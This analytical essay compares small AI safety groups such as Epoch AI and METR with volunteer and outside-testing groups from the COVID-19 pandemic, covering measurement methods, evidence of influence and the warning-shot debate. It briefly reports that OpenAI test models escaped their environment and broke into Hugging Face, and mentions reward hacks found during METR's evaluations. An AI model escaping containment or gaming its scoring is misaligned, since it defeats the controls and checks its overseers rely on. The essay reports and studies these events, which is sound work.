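# Small independent organizations in AI safety compared with the small groups that filled gaps during COVID-19

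## Which gaps did small groups fill in 2020, and how can their influence be shown?

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, private groups in the United States did work that most people expected a government agency or a company to do. Journalists and volunteers counted tests, university laboratories tested for the virus before officials had authorized them to, and a new nonprofit represented people who were willing to be infected in a vaccine trial. Small organizations now play similar roles in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems. They measure how fast AI is advancing, test large companies' models, and lobby for laws. These are all *gap-filling roles*, in which an outside group does work that a government or company should do, because nobody else is doing it.

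The clearest gap was in counting tests. By early March 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had stopped publishing the number of Americans tested. On the night of March 4, two journalists at The Atlantic wrote to every state to ask for it. Their article *Why the Pandemic Experts Failed* (The Atlantic, 2021) explains that without this number, nobody could tell whether the 150 or so known cases meant that few people were sick or that few had been tested. Within days the two had helped to found the COVID Tracking Project, whose volunteers compiled the states' figures into a national count. CJR's *The COVID Tracking Project is nearly gone* quotes the managing editor, Erin Kissane, as saying in the project's first month, "we hope the CDC will put us out of business." Alexis Madrigal, one of the two journalists, said in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's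 *Why A Major COVID-19 Tracking Project Is Shutting Down* (2021) that the job belonged with the federal government.

Outside groups also filled gaps in testing. In Seattle, the researcher Helen Chu and her colleagues were already collecting nasal swabs for a flu study. By February 25 they had begun testing for the coronavirus without government approval, and they soon found it in a local teenager who had not travelled recently, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun. Federal and state officials said the study could not be used this way because its participants had not given explicit permission and its laboratories were not certified for clinical work. Consent and certification are real safeguards, and the Seattle team bypassed them. Other outside laboratories later checked whether the antibody tests on sale worked.

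1Day Sooner, which started in 2020, spoke for volunteers in human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy, screened people under controlled conditions. More than 40,000 people have since signed up with it to express interest in early-phase medical research. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $600,000 for the group, reasoning that such trials need fewer participants and finish much sooner than ordinary ones. It is hard to say whose job it had been to speak for these volunteers. Sponsors recruit trial participants and ethics boards protect them, but neither has a duty to argue in public that willing people should have the choice.

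### The AI groups beside them

Each of the AI groups does work that involves *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. A developer can run evaluations itself or give access to a *third-party evaluator*, an outside organization that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's written statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

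The timing of testing also matters. *Internal deployment* begins when the developer's own staff start using a model for their work, which may be well before *public deployment*, when customers can use it. A model can also do damage before either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had kept one of those models secret until then, as described in *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, so an outsider with access only to released products could not have tested it.

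The *data groups* are the AI safety counterparts of the volunteer counters. Epoch AI opened in 2022 and gathers data on trends in AI. *Announcing Epoch* gives its aim as clarifying when and how transformative AI would arrive. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer. It has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it belongs in both the data pair and the evaluator pair. Apollo Research and SecureBio are also evaluators. The advocacy groups include Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation in the United States, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI.

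| Role | Missing function | Who should have supplied it | Who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, COVID-19 | A national count of tests | The CDC | COVID Tracking Project |
| Counting, AI | Public measurements of how fast AI is advancing | Government statistical or standards agencies; developers | Epoch AI, METR |
| Testing, COVID-19 | Early detection of the virus; checks on antibody tests | Federal and state health agencies | The Seattle team; other outside laboratories |
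| Testing, AI | Outside tests of dangerous capabilities; review of safety claims | A public testing body | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio |
| Speaking, COVID-19 | A voice for people willing to join infection trials | Nobody clearly; trial sponsors and ethics boards come nearest | 1Day Sooner |
| Speaking, AI | Organized pressure for rules on frontier AI | Nobody clearly; legislators and parties come nearest | Encode, MIRI |

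The AI safety groups are small only in comparison with the companies they study. The COVID Tracking Project ran largely on volunteers, whereas Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. That grant came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has funded both COVID-19 and AI safety groups in this comparison.

The table also doesn't show that the CDC fell short of an existing duty, while no agency had a comparable duty towards frontier AI in 2022. *CDC and HHS Failed to Track COVID-19 Data* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2021) cites the CDC's own commitment to "detect and respond to new and emerging health threats".

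The natural starting point for the AI side is 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within months legislators who had never had to consider language models were holding hearings on them. Almost no public body could then test one. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Epoch was already at work before the release, so ChatGPT better explains why such groups suddenly found an audience than why they exist.

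### Earlier comparisons of COVID-19 with AI risk

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used the pandemic to argue that, unless institutions improved, it was unclear that a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years rather than days, would be much safer than a fast one. She used a definition by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher: world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff was expected to be safer because people would have time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that they had a problem. Krakovna pointed out that the pandemic had offered all of those chances and that most institutions had wasted them. Despite having lived through SARS, many governments failed to use February 2020 to buy protective equipment and build up testing, and in March some commentators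 still called the disease no worse than flu. She presented the argument as fairly speculative.

Critics answered that most institutions did act within about two months. That was too slow for a virus but might be quick enough for a process that takes years. They added that people can choose not to build or release a dangerous AI system, a choice they don't have with a new disease.

The comparison has since spread outside the field. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* attributes the hesitation of 2020 partly to scientific uncertainty and partly to a failure to recognize that events had crossed a threshold. It recommends that governments build monitoring and stress tests for AI before the first emergency. A cruder version of the comparison went viral in February 2026, when the founder of an AI company wrote that disruption from AI would be "much bigger" than COVID-19. The essay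 drew more than 60 million views in two days, according to RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026), but it compared the size of the disruptions, which has little bearing on how institutions behave.

Krakovna's worry grew into a dispute about "warning shots", events alarming enough to change policy while there is still time to act. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay from the summer of 2026, takes COVID-19 as evidence that great harm does not necessarily lead to prevention. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, yet societies have taken surprisingly few of the obvious precautions, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater or filtering indoor air. The essay sets eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event has to be likely, early enough, sudden, surprising and visceral. People must then blame AI for it and turn against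 further AI development, and a policy response must be ready to adopt. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how people could draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. After an AI-assisted biological attack, companies might argue for racing ahead to build a better defensive AI.

*Warning Shots*, published in August 2026, makes the opposing case and rejects the choice of examples. It argues that politicians could mostly wait for earlier disasters to happen before acting, because their own lives were not clearly at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so it considers nuclear weapons a better precedent, since governments grasped their danger before the first detonation. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete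 nuclear disarmament, as the essay concedes, but never agreed on the details.

Both camps could cite the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether regulation would follow. But *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what alarms one person looks to another like a minor bug that engineers can patch.

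This debate is mostly about governments, and it leaves open whether a group of a few dozen people can influence one. Small groups come up mainly in two places. Someone has to supply the measurements from which people draw Gwern's "conclusion", much as case counts meant little until someone counted tests. Having a policy response ready also includes having "well positioned advocates" for it. The three pairs are therefore a comparison that still needs testing.

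### Grades of evidence

A group has reasons to claim credit for a decision, and the people who made the decision have reasons to withhold it. Three grades of evidence help to keep such claims apart:

- *Documented use*: a decision-maker cited or relied on the group's work. This does not prove that the decision changed.
- *Acknowledged change*: a decision-maker said that it altered something because of the group's work.
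- *Sequence only*: a change followed the group's demand, and no record links the two.

A change counts as acknowledged only if the decision-maker confirms the group's influence. METR writes that it prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards with measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. METR's account alone shows only that the policies followed its work. Confirmation from a developer that METR influenced its policy would be stronger evidence.

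Even a frank acknowledgement of a group's influence does not establish the *counterfactual*, which is what would probably have happened without the group. Someone else might have supplied the same finding a month later.

These grades do not suit all groups equally well. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations and does not lobby, so changes can seldom be traced to its demands, and its influence is most likely to appear as documented use of its work. Advocacy groups make demands so often that some will be followed by the change they sought, even if no one listened, and each case will count as a sequence. Evaluators' influence may leave no public trace, for example when a company quietly fixes a fault that an evaluator found under a non-disclosure agreement. *What is Epoch?* explains that Epoch AI hesitated over testing models before release because such agreements might stop it from sharing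 what it learned.

### A worked example: the White House chart

On April 27, 2020, the Trump administration published a plan for expanding coronavirus testing. The accompanying White House slides, *Opening Up America Again*, include a chart titled "United States Daily Tests" that covers mid-March to late April. The chart credits the COVID Tracking Project as its source.

The government's own publication is good evidence of this use, but how far officials depended on the project is less certain. Bloomberg's *White House Uses Data Collected By Journalists to Count Virus Tests* found nearly 3.2 million tests on the CDC's website, which the agency had last updated on April 24. The project had counted 4.93 million by that date. The totals that the president and his administration announced were close to the project's. The president announced one million tests on March 30, when the project had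 counted 973,134, and the administration announced 3.7 million on April 17, when the project had counted just under 3.6 million. However, the White House would not say where its numbers came from, and Bloomberg acknowledged that officials might have compiled their own count, using the project as one of several sources.

Nothing in the slides suggests that the count changed testing policy. The chart illustrates an effort the administration had already made to get commercial and research laboratories to expand testing. The reopening guidelines dated from April 16, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on COVID-19 Testing*. Good Morning America reported at the time that the plan left the states to write and carry out their own testing programmes, made the federal government the "supplier of last resort", and gave few specifics on how the country would reach its goals.

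Officials also used the project's numbers without adopting its founders' view that they showed a cataclysmic testing shortage. In the fact sheet issued with the plan, the White House boasted of the largest testing system in the world. Bloomberg used the same daily series to report that the highest daily count was just above 300,000 tests, when experts wanted at least 500,000 a day before the country considered reopening.

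The founders of the COVID Tracking Project hoped that a little reporting would prod the government into publishing its own figures, and the CDC did publish a data dashboard in early May. This sequence alone does not show that the project influenced the CDC. The agency had begun a programme in April to collect detailed testing data from the states, and a spokesperson had already told Bloomberg that it was consolidating its data streams, without mentioning the project.

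Without the volunteers' figure, the White House could have printed the CDC's lower one or compiled its own. It was also ready to use other outsiders, since the slides take their international comparison from Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford. A full federal replacement was much further off. The CDC's programme took just over a year to bring in every state, according to Route Fifty's *America's Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021), and the Union of Concerned Scientists date good federal data to December 2020 and January 2021. Without the volunteers, the country would probably have had a poorer count of its tests for most of 2020, but its testing plan in April would probably have been much the same.

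## Do independent AI data groups do what volunteer case counters did?

The COVID Tracking Project's volunteers collected, checked and added up the test counts that every state already kept in some form. AI data groups often have no existing numbers to compile. No company or agency keeps an official figure for how capable a model is, so Epoch AI and METR have to define a quantity, find a way to measure it and defend the result. Governments and companies cite the AI figures much as they cited the test counts, but critics can dispute far more about the AI figures, including what they measure and how.

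### How the volunteers built a national count

The project began as two spreadsheets. Alexis Madrigal and his Atlantic colleague Robinson Meyer kept one, full of quotes from health officials. Jeff Hammerbacher, an old friend of Madrigal's who had started Facebook's data team, kept the other, which he had laid out so that it could grow into a database. The three started working together in March 2020, according to BloombergQuint's *Data Heroes of Covid Tracking Project Are Still Filling U.S. Government Void*, and expected the work to last a week or two.

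From March 7, volunteers followed the same routine every day. A "checker" opened a state's website and copied its figures into the shared spreadsheet, a "double-checker" reviewed the entries, and experienced staff settled the hard cases. A shift took about three hours and covered close to 800 data points from the 50 states, five territories and the District of Columbia. The project published the results once a day, in the early evening. A BloombergQuint reporter who worked a shift got a digit wrong in Maine's figures, and someone quickly caught it.

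Software could not have done most of this. States put their numbers in PDFs and livestreamed press conferences, and kept changing the format. Hawaii's lieutenant governor usually posted hospital figures on Twitter or Instagram first, and one day in October the volunteers found them in his Instagram stories, which are temporary. A project member told PyData, a conference for programmers who work with data, that the lack of reporting standards had ruled out full automation. The project did build a system that took screenshots of its sources, so volunteers could later see what a state had published on a given day. Volunteers also wrote down where each figure came from and how the state defined it.

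In April 2020 the CDC was still telling Americans to consult their states' figures, according to Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Podcast reveals early days of COVID tracking* (2023). But some states reported the number of people tested, others the number of specimens, and others "testing encounters", which count a person once for each day they take a test. Someone who took a weekly test for a month would count as one person but four encounters. At first the project used whatever figures it could get, usually by adding a state's positive and negative results. In August 2020 it began switching states to specimens or encounters, one at a time. By September 17 it had switched four. That day it applied the change to the national total, which rose by 2,136,206 tests spread over the months since March.

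The volunteers, too, had to make decisions about method, including which figures to leave out. The project never calculated the share of tests that came back positive, because the result depended on which unit a state used to count tests. In November 2020 it stopped showing a national figure for recoveries, because many states reported none and the rest had no common definition. Still, the volunteers were adding up tests that laboratories had run and states had recorded.

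Late in 2020 the project had 300 active volunteers, 30 paid staff and $1.42 million in donations, about a sixteenth of the single grant that Epoch AI lists. Sources differ on how many people took part in total. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why COVID Tracking Project will stop reporting data March 7* (2021) gives more than 400 contributors, some of whom worked over 300 shifts, while UCSF Library's *The COVID Tracking Project Archive* gives more than 800 volunteers and staff.

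The COVID Tracking Project counted more than 1,000 academic papers and 7,700 news stories that cited its data, and it lists two presidential administrations, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration among its users. Besides the White House chart, documented uses include at least 11 letters in which federal lawmakers drew on its figures to demand answers from government leaders and commercial laboratories.

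In April 2020 the project began giving each state a letter grade for its data, a more direct attempt to change what governments did. At first only 10 states earned an A or A+, and by November 40 states and territories did. BloombergQuint credits the project with helping to force this improvement, which is plausible, because a state could raise its grade by publishing more. But the states were under pressure from many directions, and unless a state official confirms that the grades mattered, we know only that the improvement came after the grading began. The grades also measured only how complete a state's data was, not how accurate.

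In late spring the CDC set up a team of more than a dozen people to collect figures from state websites overnight and confirm them with the states in the morning. This was close to what the volunteers had been doing since March, but again no official said the agency had copied them.

### Why the project could close

Madrigal told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that every few months the team checked whether the available federal data was good enough for them to stop. From December 2020, the project published federal hospital figures next to its own. The two sets were very similar after allowing for differences in definitions and reporting times.

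When the founders announced the end of the project in February 2021, they pointed to three federal sources, all listed in Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates* (2021): hospital data from the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's vaccine tracker, and the CDC's county-level testing data. The founders still saw "substantial gaps" but judged that the agencies were now able and willing to do the work. Daily updates stopped on March 7, 2021, a year after they began. Johns Hopkins University also began compiling testing data, according to Campus Technology's *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021), so the government did not take over everything.

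The volunteers could judge when to stop because someone else had started counting the same thing. AI data groups can hope that someone else will start collecting some of their figures, but not all of them.

### What Epoch AI counts and what it constructs

Epoch AI publishes data on AI models, data centres, the owners of AI chips, AI companies and public use of AI. One of its basic measures is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and tracking training compute over time shows how fast developers are scaling up.

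AI developers know how much compute they use for training but often keep it secret. The CDC was in a similar position in 2020. Ryan Panchadsaram, an adviser to the COVID Tracking Project, complained that the agency had "all the pipes" but made only a few of its datasets public. The project's volunteers could get data from the states instead, but Epoch AI has no such second source, so it works from whatever evidence is public.

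If a developer has revealed a model's size, Epoch AI can use a rule of thumb to estimate the computation used in training. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations.

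When the hardware is better known than the model, the estimate starts from the chips. If a developer ran 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each averaged 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The percentage is usually a guess, and at 30% the total would fall to 2.3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI also uses evidence such as satellite images and building permits to work out how much power a data centre can draw.

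Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are the closest that AI data groups come to case counting. The developer has the correct number in its records and could settle any dispute by publishing it. If a law forced developers to disclose these numbers, Epoch AI could stop estimating them, much as the volunteers stopped counting cases.

Epoch AI could not hand over its measure of capability as easily. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. A single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they get nearly everything right, and developers report results on different benchmarks. The index deals with both problems by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. A good result on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than the same result on an easy one. Two models tested on different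 benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models were tested on both.

There is no known true value to check such an index against. Its units are arbitrary, and a single number doesn't show that a model may be excellent at mathematics and poor at something else. The index also depends on the quality of the tests that go into it, because a correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key has an error. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

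### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, has a more intuitive unit. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, as they complete each task as quickly as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the task's length would be two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

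The model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps, and uses a small practice set to make any adjustments. In the real test, the model tries each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total. Staff look for "reward hacks", in which the model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

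METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly certain success on short tasks to nearly certain failure on long ones. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × log₂(*h* / *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by β, the slope, each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and *p* is 50%. METR therefore takes the horizon to be the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

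A hypothetical model might have a horizon of four hours and a slope of ln 2, or about 0.69. With that slope, the formula reduces to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *h* / *t*, so the odds halve each time the task length doubles.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

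An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so this model's horizon falls from four hours to one hour at that success rate. At 99%, it would be less than two and a half minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Real models can have a flatter curve. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio between them is almost 11 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in the invented case. Someone who reads a headline about a "five-hour" model therefore learns very little about what they could rely on it to do.

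The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to be how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Even near a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

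METR's chart of these horizons over time has made it famous. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When METR enlarged its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024, so anyone projecting the trend has to choose between the two rates.

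### A correction, and a shortage of long tasks

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following its data too closely. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours in February to about 12, although the tasks and the model's results were the same. The COVID Tracking Project's jump of two million tests in September 2020 also came from a change of method, but both its old and new totals were counts of things that states had recorded.

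METR has had more trouble with the length of its tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by then the best models were solving some of the hardest. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration early in 2026 was real.

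In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its staff had anticipated the problem. In an informal poll, about a dozen of them gave METR only around a 60% chance of still having a comparable measure to report at the end of 2026.

The chart also has gaps. METR says it has limited capacity and that nobody should treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In spring 2026 the chart still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The case counters were able to cover every state every day because checking one more state took a volunteer minutes.

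Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. He found that difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

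Models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 may be an artifact of the measurement. That does not explain the growth since then, from 40 minutes to many hours, because Fithian found the relationship close to linear in that range.

### Do the horizons describe real work?

METR's harshest critics object to its tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A computer must be able to score every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also argues that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group.

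As Witkin acknowledges, METR had already listed most of these differences in its original paper. METR now says that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does similar work in their own job. It thinks an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee could. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a computer scores it.

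METR defends its work by pointing to the trend. It found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, though the time horizons themselves were very different. If real jobs are always, say, ten times harder for AI than METR's tasks, the chart is wrong about what models can do today but right about how fast they are improving. Witkin's criticism of the tasks applies much less to this weaker claim about the rate of improvement. The claim would be wrong, though, if the gap between tests and real work were growing.

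Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that it is growing, using data from inside companies, much of it from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimated how long its researchers' tasks would take a person and checked how often its agents completed them alone. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents alone completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

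A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, perhaps a little more, in October. METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and tasks were different, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless tests differ greatly from everyday research. This supports METR's warnings about its own chart and counts against the people who ignored them.

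Naam's evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, but his data cover only a few months at one company. OpenAI has also cautioned that its staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If researchers handed over harder work once the easy work was going well, the success rate would understate the models' progress.

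METR responded to the shortage of long tasks and the complaint about realism with a new set of measurements, published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

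The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The new tests come closer to real work, but they also move METR further from counting. Researchers may well disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, though they would agree on how long a task took.

### Who uses the figures, and for what

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it wants its research to feed "company risk management and government risk tracking". Public bodies have used that research. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, fitted its own trend to METR's 80% horizons and found that they were doubling roughly every four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which scientists wrote for a group of governments, also draws on METR's horizons. Neither example shows that a government made a different decision because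 of METR's research.

The chart has probably had more effect on opinion. Witkin quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described it as the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are more directly relevant to law, because several rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold.

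Epoch AI published compute estimates before any of these rules existed, so its data could have influenced the choice of numbers, but none of the three texts cites it. Even the "sequence only" grade doesn't quite fit, because Epoch AI never asked for a threshold.

Its data has a clearer use now that the thresholds exist. When a developer keeps its training compute secret, outsiders need an estimate to tell which rules apply. The invented model above, with 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would be above the European threshold, so the presumption would apply, but below the American one. If that estimate were four times too high, the model's actual compute would be below the European threshold too.

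AI developers also use outside groups' tools to measure their own progress. OpenAI tracks its progress on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By that measure, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI uses this index even though it has the resources to create its own. It also sorts tasks by how long they would take a person, which looks like METR's method, though the resemblance alone doesn't show where the idea came from.

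The figures have come closest to affecting a decision at Anthropic, whose safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will count the threshold as met when it sees or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic can't apply that rule without measuring how fast capabilities are advancing.

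In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after Anthropic gave it unusually deep access. The main result, as the blogger Zvi summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR expressed Anthropic's progress in terms of Epoch AI's index, so its measurement depends partly on another data group's work.

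The threshold falls in the middle of that interval. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't settle the question from the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. If Anthropic declares the threshold met and credits METR's study, that would be an acknowledged change, but so far it has done neither.

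## Do third-party evaluators do what outside testers did?

Like the California laboratories that compared antibody tests in 2020, third-party evaluators mostly check what producers say about their products. They rarely work like the Seattle Flu Study, which looked for a danger that the authorities were not testing for. The comparison with the antibody testers is weakest on access. The California team could test kits already on sale, but an evaluator can see an AI model before its release only if the developer agrees, and the developer can set conditions.

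### Two kinds of outside tester in 2020

The Seattle Flu Study had been running since November 2018. *Early detection of Covid-19 through a citywide pandemic surveillance platform* (Chu, Englund and colleagues, 2020) describes one part of it, in which people with symptoms enrolled online, received a kit by rapid delivery, swabbed their own noses and mailed the sample back. Helen Chu and state health officials asked the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let her team test these swabs for the new virus, but both agencies refused, according to The Week's *A Seattle lab uncovered Washington's coronavirus outbreak only after defying federal regulators*.

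The team got its first positive result on February 28, from a swab collected four days earlier. The same letter is mistaken in calling this the first documented American case of community transmission at the time, meaning an infection with no link to travel. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman and colleagues, 2020), a CDC report co-written by several of the Seattle researchers, dates the confirmation of a California case to February 26.

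The Seattle team did more to show how the virus was spreading. It tested its older swabs and found no virus in 5,270 samples from January 1 to February 20. It found eight positives among 1,255 samples from the week beginning February 21 (0.6%), and 29 among 1,862 from the week after (1.6%). GeekWire reported that genetic differences between the viruses pointed to six weeks of undetected spread. Jorden and colleagues later dated the common ancestor of most of the Seattle viruses to about February 1, which suggests closer to four weeks.

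An ethics board decided after March 4 that the team could report its results to health authorities and participants, but that month state regulators, citing Medicare rules, told the team to "stop testing altogether". By then the FDA had given emergency clearance to a virology laboratory at the University of Washington, and a member of the study team suggested that the team would use that laboratory's data. The Seattle team had therefore filled this gap for only a week or two before an authorized laboratory could start.

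The California team worked on a different problem, unreviewed antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. On March 16, 2020, the FDA let companies sell these tests without its review as long as they validated the tests themselves and notified the agency. Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had said they planned to sell one, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech.

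*Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance* (Whitman, Hiatt and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 of these tests. Ten were cartridges that show a coloured line, like a home pregnancy test, and two were laboratory assays. The team ran them on 128 samples from 79 patients with confirmed infections and on 108 samples that blood donors had given before July 2018. The virus was not yet circulating then, so any positive result on the donors' samples had to be false. Two people read each cartridge without knowing which kind of sample it held.

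The tests gave false positives on between 0 and 15.7% of the old samples. A high rate is a serious problem when few people have had the disease. Suppose 1,000 people take the worst test and only 10 of them have antibodies. The test might catch nine of the 10, but it would also wrongly flag about 156 of the other 990, so a person who tested positive would have roughly a 5% chance of having antibodies. Even the best result was uncertain, because a test with no false positives in 108 samples could still have a true false-positive rate of more than 3%.

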